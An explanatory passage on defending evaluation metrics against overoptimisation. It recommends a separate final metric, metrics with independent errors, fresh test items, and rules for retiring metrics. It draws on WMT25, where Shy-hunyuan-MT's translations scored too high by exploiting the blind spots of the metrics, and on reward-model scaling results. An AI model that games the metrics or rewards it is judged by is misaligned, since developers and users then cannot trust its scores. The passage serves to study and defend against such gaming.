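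The best-supported defence is a separate metric for the final check. Lavie and colleagues warn developers not to evaluate a system with any metric that played a part in its training, and the human ratings at WMT25 show why. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to train and to check GPT-4o, which created the same weakness. The final metric should make different mistakes from the training metric, and one trained on the same human grades may not be different enough. If a developer consults the final metric after every change, it also becomes a target, so it is best to save it for the end.

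Combining several metrics helps only if their errors are largely independent. In the example with normal noise, the best of 100 candidates by one metric has a true quality of 1.8. Averaging two metrics with independent errors raises this to 2.0, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it stays at 1.8. The organisers of WMT25 combined five metrics partly to counter tuning, but Shy-hunyuan-MT still came first almost everywhere. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that trained metrics tend to agree with one another, and that some developers had also used an AI judge as a reward. The disagreement between the trained metrics and the judges was more informative than the average. A team could have people look at the outputs when this disagreement is large.

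New test items protect against leaks and memorised answers. WMT writes a new test each year from recent texts, and its 2025 news articles dated from February of that year. But Shy-hunyuan-MT's translations still scored too high on these new texts because the metric's blind spots stayed the same. Developers have to update the metric to fix those. For reward models, Gao and colleagues calculated that if people grade new answers and the team retrains the proxy in k rounds, the final gold score would rise by β × d × ln k. Four rounds instead of one would add 1.4 × β × d. Gao and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that α and β stay the same in every round. Their calculation also leaves the α term unchanged, so new rounds would not reduce the error from ordinary noise.

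Rules for retiring a metric have the least evidence behind them. The main argument for them is that metrics such as BLEU and FID stay in use long after researchers have shown their faults. A benchmark's owners could decide in advance to replace it when the best models are within the margin of error of a perfect score, when an audit finds leaked answers, or when its agreement with human judgements of current models drops below a stated level. WMT already measures this agreement for translation metrics in its yearly comparison. Scores from a new metric can't be compared directly with earlier results, so the owners should score some old models with the replacement before retiring the old metric.
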